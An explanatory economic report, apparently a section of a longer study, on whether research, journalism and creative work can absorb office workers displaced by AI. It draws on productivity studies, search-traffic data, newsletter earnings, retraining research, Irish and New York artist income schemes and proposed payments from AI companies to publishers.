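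Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accepted that the problem was real but argued that it explained only part of the rise. When they compared their detector with random flags applied at the same rate, adopters' output was still about 13 to 20% higher. Among authors with flagged papers in 2023, output rose 17 to 25% between the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2024, but that comparison has no control group, so it includes any general growth in publishing. Their most cautious test, which included later AI adopters in the comparison group, gave an increase of 7%.

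A rise of 7 to 25% is therefore more credible than the original 36 to 60%. AI may not have caused even this smaller rise, because ambitious authors may both adopt new tools early and write more. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that AI was the cause. The estimates are also based on the models of 2023 and early 2024, which were much weaker than today's.

An increase in published papers does not mean an increase in academic jobs. If every candidate for a professorship has 20% more publications, the hiring committee still appoints one person. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds that language models still have only a limited effect on research as a whole.

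#### What the extra papers do to peer review

Before a journal publishes a paper, other researchers review it, usually without pay. If a field submits 1,000 papers a year and each needs three reviews, a 20% rise in submissions adds 600 reviews, which the same people have to find time to write. More submissions therefore create plenty of extra work but almost no wages. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes both authors and reviewers turning to AI to cope.

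Reviewers can also no longer rely on complex writing as a sign of quality. In papers without signs of AI use, Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. In AI-assisted papers, it tended to go with a lower chance. They found the same pattern in 28,000 reviews for a leading machine-learning conference, so the result does not depend on using publication to measure quality.

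Kusumegi and colleagues worry that reviewers who can no longer judge a paper by its writing will rely more on the author's reputation and university. That would hurt newcomers most, and research already favours graduates of a few universities. A study that Anft cites found that about 80% of US-trained professors earned their doctorates at 20% of universities.

### What scientists do with the time they save

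Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking. The figures are the scientists' own estimates, and Google sells AI tools, but it has little reason to exaggerate a growing backlog.

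A growing backlog could increase employment. Suppose a laboratory used to have ten ideas a month and test all of them, and now has twenty. It might hire technicians to run the other ten experiments and analysts to check the results. Some of these jobs take much less training than a doctorate, so they may suit a former office worker better than a research post would.

But the laboratory may have no room for more equipment and no money for more staff. It then keeps testing ten ideas a month, and the backlog grows by ten a month without creating any jobs. It might even need fewer people. If each member of a team of ten saves seven hours a week, the total is 70 hours, nearly two full-time jobs, so a professor whose grant has shrunk could let two contracts lapse without losing much output.

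If employers are trying to clear the backlog, vacancies and pay for laboratory staff should both rise, so tracking them would help separate the two readings. Given the funding figures, a shortage of money looks like the better explanation for American universities for now. A drug company with a promising compound has more reason to pay for extra tests. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (2026) presents a model in which AI makes researchers' time more valuable, so where it helps them spot the best projects, they become pickier about which ones to develop. Part of the backlog may therefore be ideas that nobody thinks are worth testing.

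AI now also produces new results of its own in mathematics and computer science. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas, which they verified, simplified and clarified.

### Newsroom jobs

U.S. newsrooms were shrinking long before AI could write an article. The Pew Research Center's *U.S. newsroom employment has fallen 26% since 2008* (2021) counted about 114,000 newsroom employees in 2008 and 85,000 in 2020. Online-only publishers gained about 11,000 jobs over that period, which replaced only about a quarter of the roughly 40,000 that newspapers lost.

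The losses in written publishing and broadcasting since then suggest the decline has continued. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 49,000 reporters, news analysts and journalists in 2024 and expected the number to fall by about 4% over ten years. Their median pay was a little over $60,000, far above what most authors earn from writing, but that figure excludes the self-employed. If 1% of American workers wanted to become journalists, there would be more than 30 for every existing job.

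### AI answers and publishers' traffic

News sites earn money from their visitors through advertisements and subscriptions. Many of those visitors come from Google, which since 2024 has put AI-written summaries above many of its search results. A reader who wants to know why a train line has closed may get the answer there without visiting the newspaper that reported it.

In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), Pew analyzed the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary search result on 15% of the pages without a summary and 8% of the pages with one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of the pages that had one.

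These figures give a rough estimate of how many clicks websites lose to summaries. Out of 100 searches, the 82 without a summary lead to about 12.3 clicks and the 18 with one lead to about 1.6, or 13.9 in total. Without summaries, the 100 searches would have led to 15 clicks, so summaries reduce clicks by about 7%. If every search had a summary, the loss would be 40%. These estimates are probably too high, because Google tends to show summaries for questions, and people may click less after asking a question even without a summary.

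Publishers' own data are similar. Digital Content Next, a trade group, reported that the median publisher among 19 of its members got 10% less traffic from Google in May and June 2025 than a year earlier. Google replied that total clicks to websites were fairly stable. Both claims could be true if people were searching more, or if clicks were moving from news publishers to forums and videos.

The effect on revenue depends on how much a publisher relies on search. Suppose a site gets 10 million visits a month, 40% of them from Google, and earns $20 per thousand visits, or $200,000 a month. If it loses 10% of its Google traffic, its revenue falls by 4%. If it loses half of that traffic, revenue falls by 20%, or $480,000 a year, enough to pay six reporters $80,000 each.

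Business Insider cut about a fifth of its staff in May 2025, and its chief executive, Barbara Peng, cited extreme falls in traffic. The analytics company Similarweb estimated that the site's visits from search had fallen by 55% in three years. Google's AI summaries had been widely available for only the last of those years, so changes in how Google ranks pages and readers' move to social media must explain part of the fall. Some publishers receive licence fees from AI companies, which may offset some of the loss.

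### Independent newsletters

Journalists who lose their jobs can now sell a newsletter directly to readers. On Substack, the best-known site for this, writers set their own subscription price and the company keeps 10%. After Substack's fee and card fees, a writer who charges $5 a month receives about $4. She needs about 830 paying subscribers to earn $40,000 a year. If one in twenty people on her mailing list pays, she needs a list of nearly 17,000.

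Substack said in March 2025 that it had passed five million paid subscriptions. If the average subscription brings in $80 a year, readers pay $400 million a year and writers keep about $360 million. Split equally, that would pay 9,000 writers $40,000 each. Newspapers lost more than four times as many jobs between 2008 and 2020.

A few writers earn much of the money on Substack. In late 2021, when it had about a million paid subscriptions, the company said its top ten publications together earned more than $20 million a year. If subscriptions averaged $80 a year, that was about a quarter of what readers paid. Substack publishes less about its ordinary writers, but on Patreon, the nearest comparison, the median creator earned less than $75 a month in most of the groups that researchers studied. Many of the most successful newsletter writers also brought readers from newspaper or television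 jobs, an advantage that displaced office workers do not have.

### Research and journalism compared

The table applies the four conditions for absorbing displaced workers to the two fields.

| Condition | Research | Journalism |
|---|---|---|
| Does total spending grow? | US public funding is under pressure, and industry's share of new PhDs' jobs has slipped | Search traffic is falling, and paid newsletters are growing from a small base |
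| Do workers keep enough of it? | Mostly yes, through salaries, though AI and equipment compete for the same budgets | AI answers keep some readers away from publishers; newsletter writers keep most of what subscribers pay |
| Is the money spread evenly? | Fairly evenly within a rank, with a wide gap in security between permanent and temporary staff | Fairly evenly among salaried reporters, very unevenly among newsletter writers |
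| Can newcomers get in? | Slowly, after years of training and usually from a few universities | Easily as a newsletter writer, but rarely at a living wage |

Both fields have trouble with the first condition. Research has better prospects because a government or company could decide to fund more of it, while a publisher can't decide to have more readers. The scientists' backlogs also suggest that extra staff would have work to do. Research would still absorb people slowly, since even a large rise in funding would go first to the thousands of trained postdocs already waiting for permanent posts.

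## Who can move into creative work, and what payment schemes change

Displaced office workers compete with trained postdocs for research jobs, and with people who have years of practice in writing, music and illustration. Nobody seems to have published a study that follows a large group of laid-off clerks for several years and records how many became illustrators, authors or reporters, and what they earned. The nearest evidence comes from research on people who lost other kinds of jobs.

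### Changing occupation after losing a job

In *How General Is Human Capital?*, Gathmann and Schönberg (2010) followed the careers of German workers and found that people who changed occupation tended to move to one with similar tasks. The more experience they had, the more similar the tasks were. Skill at particular tasks accounted for up to 52% of their wage growth, so people who move to an unrelated occupation lose much of the skill that raised their pay. A bookkeeper can use most of her skills in payroll or auditing, but few in illustration.

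Some office skills carry over to creative work. A claims processor who has written thousands of clear letters could edit reports or write instruction manuals. But AI is good at this sort of writing, and clients on Upwork have cut back on hiring for it more than for design or video.

Even displaced workers who find ordinary new jobs often lose a lot of income. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, found that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who left struggling firms suffered lasting losses averaging 25% of their previous annual earnings. A clerk earning $50,000 would drop to $37,500, still nearly twice the $20,000 that the median full-time American author earned from writing and related work in 2022. The Pennsylvania data come from the 1980s, so the figure may be wrong for office workers today, but even a loss twice as large would leave the clerk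 earning more than the median author.

Retraining can reduce the loss. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) studied an American programme that helps people who lose their jobs to foreign trade. Some officials approved applications more readily than others, so approval was partly luck, and Hyman could compare similar workers with and without help. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, but by the end of that period their annual earnings were no longer higher.

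Randomised trials have also found that some training programmes raise low-paid workers' earnings by more than a tenth. These programmes, described in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz and colleagues, 2022), screen applicants and then train them for jobs that local employers are trying to fill, in fields such as health care, computing and manufacturing. The method needs employers with vacancies, and illustration and fiction have few. If a college taught 1,000 clerks to draw well, clients would have little reason to commission more pictures, so the graduates would mostly take jobs from other illustrators.

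### Savings and contacts

Newcomers also need money to live on while they become known. Suppose a woman needs $30,000 a year and earns $8,000 from creative work in the first year, $15,000 in the second and $22,000 in the third. She needs $45,000 from savings or family to get through those three years, and most authors never earn $22,000 a year.

*Class Ceiling* (2026), a British report led by Nazir Afzal, the chancellor of the University of Manchester, identifies low pay as a major barrier for working-class people in the creative industries. According to Ormerod, the report also cites class discrimination and a lack of the social connections needed to get in. Ormerod thinks the warnings about AI overlook the real problem, which is that a few stars take most of the money with or without AI, so people without family support give up.

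The barriers to creative work are older than AI, but AI could raise them by taking away the small paid jobs that supported people without family money. A former office worker may have savings or a redundancy payment, which would leave her better off than many working-class beginners, but she is less likely than they are to know anyone who commissions work.

### Learning on the job

In *The Starving Artist vs. A.I*, the sociologists Petre and Ticona argue that AI will replace the routine work that artists learn from. They spent a year interviewing authors, screenwriters, voice actors and illustrators. One illustrator, Karla Ortiz, who comes from a lower-middle-class family in Puerto Rico, supported herself early on by colouring comics and making art for video game companies. She said she could not have made a living as an artist without those jobs, and that many people cannot find them today.

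Petre and Ticona point out that the best creators were usually average first. This weakens technology executives' frequent reply that AI will replace only average creators. A mediocre writer of 25 may be a very good one at 45 if somebody pays her to practise in between. If it takes 3,000 hours of practice to reach a professional standard, someone with 30 hours of junior work a week gets there in about two years, while someone practising unpaid for ten hours a week around another job needs about six.

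Petre and Ticona's interviews can't show how many junior jobs have been lost. But the platform studies support the interviews, since simple jobs disappeared fastest and clients asked for fewer beginners even in growing fields. Petre and Ticona also think companies may replace juniors before AI can do the work well, because managers who don't understand a new technology tend to copy each other.

People who keep getting work may learn less from it. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, argues that clients increasingly draft with AI and pay a freelancer to correct the result. A writer who spends her days correcting AI drafts no longer practises writing, and unlike a salaried employee she has no employer to train her. Rajpal expects the damage to compound, because AI will eventually correct its own drafts, and by then the freelancer will have lost her old skill without learning a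 new one.

Translation went through this change before ChatGPT, as clients moved from paying for translations to paying a lower rate for corrections of machine translations. If a translator charges ten cents a word and translates 400 words an hour, she earns $40 an hour. If a client offers six cents a word to correct a machine draft, she has to correct about 667 words an hour to earn the same. That may be hard, because correcting a fluent but inaccurate draft can take more care than translating from scratch.

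Rajpal's short position paper draws on other people's research and an unfinished interview study, and does not measure anyone's skill. Rajpal also acknowledges that freelancers use AI to learn. A fair test would have freelancers write or translate something without AI at the start and end of a year, then compare those who mostly corrected AI drafts with those who mostly wrote their own. Correcting AI drafts may still be the easiest paid work for a former clerk to get, because clients believe almost anyone can do it, but that belief is also why it pays badly.

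### Ireland's basic income for artists

Governments and charities can pay creative workers more than the market does, and Ireland tested such payments in a randomised trial. According to BIEN's *Overview of the Basic Income for the Arts in Ireland pilot* (2025), more than 8,200 eligible people applied in 2022. The government chose 2,000 of them at random to receive €325 a week, and another 1,000 as a control group, who received €650 a year for completing surveys. The weekly payments were taxable and ran from August 2022 to February 2026, with no limit on recipients' other earnings.

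After two years, recipients of Ireland's basic income for artists spent 11 more hours a week on art than the control group, including 5.3 more hours making work, according to Creatives Unite's *Ireland* (2025). Novara Media's *Ireland’s Basic Income for Artists Has Been a Runaway Success* (2025) reports that they also worked 3.5 fewer hours a week outside the arts and finished 3.9 more works every six months. The payment also kept people in the field. The share of the control group who had done no arts work in the previous six months rose from 6% to 13.5% in two years, while the share of recipients never went above 5.5%.

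Even so, The Irish Times' *‘Life changing’ income scheme for artists means more spend time on work* (2024) reports that after a year only 31.1% of recipients said they could support themselves from their work in the arts, against 23.4% of the control group. In October 2024 almost 30% of recipients could not afford two or more basic items, down from over 56% at the start but still about twice the national rate.

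The Irish government's headline figure for its Basic Income for the Arts pilot is that society got back €1.39 for every euro spent. The table adds up the yearly benefits listed in the government's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million*, which summarises a study by the consultancy Alma Economics.

| Benefit, 2023 to 2025 | € million |
|---|---|
| Better wellbeing | 79.9 |
| Value to audiences | 16.9 |
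| Extra income from arts work | 21.8 |
| Lost income from other work | −19.2 |
| Tax on the change in income | 0.9 |
| Total | 100.4 |

The net cost was about €72 million, after the state recovered some of the money through tax and lower welfare payments. About four fifths of the benefit is better wellbeing, which the consultants converted into money. Without it, the scheme returned 28 cents per euro. The wellbeing gains are real, since recipients reported much less anxiety and depression than the control group. But €325 a week would probably also make a displaced clerk happier, even if she did no creative work.

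The two income changes nearly cancel out, leaving a net gain of about €435 a year for each recipient, so people mostly replaced other earnings with earnings from art. According to the same press release, arts income rose by over €500 a month and other income fell by around €280, which would be a gain of more than €2,600 a year. The release does not explain the difference. On either figure, recipients could not have kept up their new way of working without the payment.

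The Irish government's *Basic Income for the Arts* also found no effect of the pilot on the price of commissions. But the trial couldn't test the entry model, in which aid draws people in until market earnings fall by the amount of the aid. Recipients and the control group sold in the same market, so a fall in prices would have affected both groups, and the number of places was fixed in advance.

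#### The permanent scheme

Ireland made the scheme permanent in 2026, but each artist gets the money for only three years out of any six, and newcomers have little chance of getting it. The pilot accepted creative arts workers and people who had trained in the previous five years, according to the Irish government's *Basic Income for the Arts Pilot Scheme*. The Irish government's *Basic Income for the Arts Scheme 2026* (2026) excludes "amateur or aspiring artists" and reserves at most 100 of the 2,000 places for people who graduated from a relevant course in 2024 or 2025. Its example of someone who does not qualify is a person who has always wanted to be a writer and is drafting a first book.

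The Irish government's *Basic Income for the Arts Scheme 2026-2029 Guidelines for Application* (2026) requires established artists to supply three proofs of professional practice, at least two of them from Irish organisations. Accepted proofs include a recently released single, a press review, rent for a studio and a tax return that shows any income from art. A former clerk could therefore qualify after a year or two of serious work, but she would have to support herself during those years, when she would need the money most.

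More than 10,000 people applied to Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts scheme. By 4 December 2026 the government had selected only 1,247, and it was waiting to settle the last 16 of 166 appeals before choosing the remaining recipients (Baker, 2026, *Update on Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts*). The first 780 had heard in mid-October that they had been selected (Loughlin, 2026, *Rollout of Basic Income for arts Scheme described as a 'shambles'*). The government had promised first payments before the end of the year, backdated to September, but some artists will get nothing until 2027, according to The Irish Times' *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (2026). The pilot's final report has not appeared.

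The scheme is unlikely to grow soon. Next year's budget provides €34.4 million for a full year of payments (Casey, 2026, *The Arts Council welcomes funding increase in Budget 2027*), enough for about 2,035 people at €16,900 each.

### Guaranteed income and salaries in New York

Creatives Rebuild New York, a charity-funded programme in New York State, was open to more kinds of people. It paid 2,400 artists $1,000 a month for 18 months from 2022. Applicants had to show that they practised an art and that their income was too low to cover the local cost of living. Those who had never earned money from art could qualify by using it to serve their community. The programme excluded purely commercial work such as wedding photography. It received 22,620 applications and accepted about one in nine.

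In *Testing the Empirical Validity of the Work Preference Labor Supply Model*, Noonan and Woronkowicz (2026) compared participants with applicants who were not selected. The programme chose people by a lottery that gave disadvantaged groups better odds, and the researchers weighted the data to correct for this. Participants worked 3.9 more hours a week on their art and 2.4 fewer outside the arts, and they earned less from both. This fits Throsby's model of artists who value time for art above extra pay.

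The fall in earnings is less certain than the change in hours. About 56% of participants answered the survey, but only 23% of the others did, and weighting cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded. Respondents also reported their own earnings by the week, month or year, and a few answers were implausibly large, although the findings held when the researchers capped them. In another study of the same programme, described in WashU's *Guaranteed income improved artists’ finances, innovation*, Stephen Roll and his colleagues combined survey answers with payment card records and found no evidence that the payments had reduced artists' other income.

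Ireland's recipients increased their hours on art much more than New York's did. Ireland paid them more, about €1,400 a month, for twice as long, so they could plan further ahead. In both places, the money went to people who were already artists. Almost 94% of New York's unsuccessful applicants had done some artistic work in the past year, so the programme provides no evidence of what a displaced office worker would do with the same payment.

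The same organisation also ran a jobs scheme that paid 307 artists a salary of $65,000 a year to work with 126 community organisations between July 2022 and July 2024, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *AEP Evaluation Report* (2025). This comes closer to absorbing workers than any other scheme here, because an artist can live on that salary without a second job. It is also by far the most expensive per person.

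The table shows what each scheme would cost if it paid 1% or 5% of American workers. It leaves out administrative costs and any money the government would recover in tax.

| Scheme | Payment per person per year | 1.6 million people | 8 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York guaranteed income | $12,000 | $19 billion | $96 billion |
| Irish basic income | €16,900 | €27 billion | €135 billion |
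| New York salaries | $65,000 | $104 billion | $520 billion |

Even the cheapest entry is more than 90 times the 2025 budget of the National Endowment for the Arts, the US government's arts agency (about $207 million). A government that could find that much money would also have to justify paying only artists. Paying every displaced worker would let people choose creative work without requiring officials to judge who is an artist.

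### Payments from AI companies

Creators' groups often propose that AI companies should pay for the works their models learned from. The largest payment so far is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A court gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The settlement covers about half a million titles, or roughly $3,000 per title before lawyers' fees. An author who splits this equally with her publisher gets $1,500 at most.

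Anthropic's copyright settlement pays newcomers nothing, because it covers only books that Anthropic downloaded in 2021 and 2022 and whose owners had registered them with the US Copyright Office in time. It is a single payment for past piracy, so it gives authors no continuing income from AI. Even if AI companies paid the same amount every year and it were shared among eight million displaced workers, each would receive about $190. Paying each of them $40,000 a year would take 213 such settlements annually.

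News publishers could receive regular payments, because AI systems need fresh reporting to answer questions about current events. Microsoft announced a marketplace for such payments in February 2026. Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, several of whom work for Microsoft, tested ways of dividing the money among publishers in *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026). They took 1,974 answers to search queries about the war between Iran and the United States and split the news coverage into facts and comments. On average, 22.4 publishers had carried each fact or comment that the answers cited.

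Under equal sharing, every publisher that carried an item gets the same part of its value. If an answer cites n items and m_b publishers carried item b, a publisher's share of the payment is

$$\text{share} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} \frac{1}{m_b}$$

where the sum runs over the cited items that it carried. Suppose an answer cites ten items and earns publishers ten cents. An item that 20 publishers carried pays each of them a twentieth of a cent. A first-publication rule would instead pay the whole cent to whoever had it first. Mobius and colleagues also tried a third rule, which rewards publishers for material that the answer could not do without.

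| Payment rule | Money going to the top 10 | Money going to the top 50 | Publishers that get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | 23.2% | 50.1% | 0% |
| First publication | 34.6% | 68.5% | 34.6% |
| Indispensable material | 33.4% | 63.9% | 12.3% |

Rewarding originality concentrates the money in a small number of large organisations, because they break most of the news. Equal sharing spreads it more widely, but if 20 more websites rewrote the item in the example, perhaps with AI, the original reporters' share would halve. A newcomer with a website could collect money by rewriting stories, but she would be taking it from the people who reported them.

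Commentary may offer a newsletter writer a better opening than news. About 35 publishers carried the average news item, while fewer than six carried the average comment piece, and almost half of the comment pieces had only one publisher. A writer with her own analysis would keep most of its value under equal sharing or first publication, provided the search engine found her.

The ranking of publishers under the first-publication rule depends on unreliable data. Many articles had a date but no time, and one small specialist site came fourth, probably because its recorded publication times were too early. The study covers only one heavily reported story, so the shares could differ for other kinds of news.

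None of the rules determines the total amount paid. If AI companies paid the 1,103 publishers in the comparison $100 million a year, those outside the top fifty would receive an average of about $47,000 each under equal sharing and $30,000 under first publication. Neither amount would cover the median American reporter's salary of a little over $60,000.
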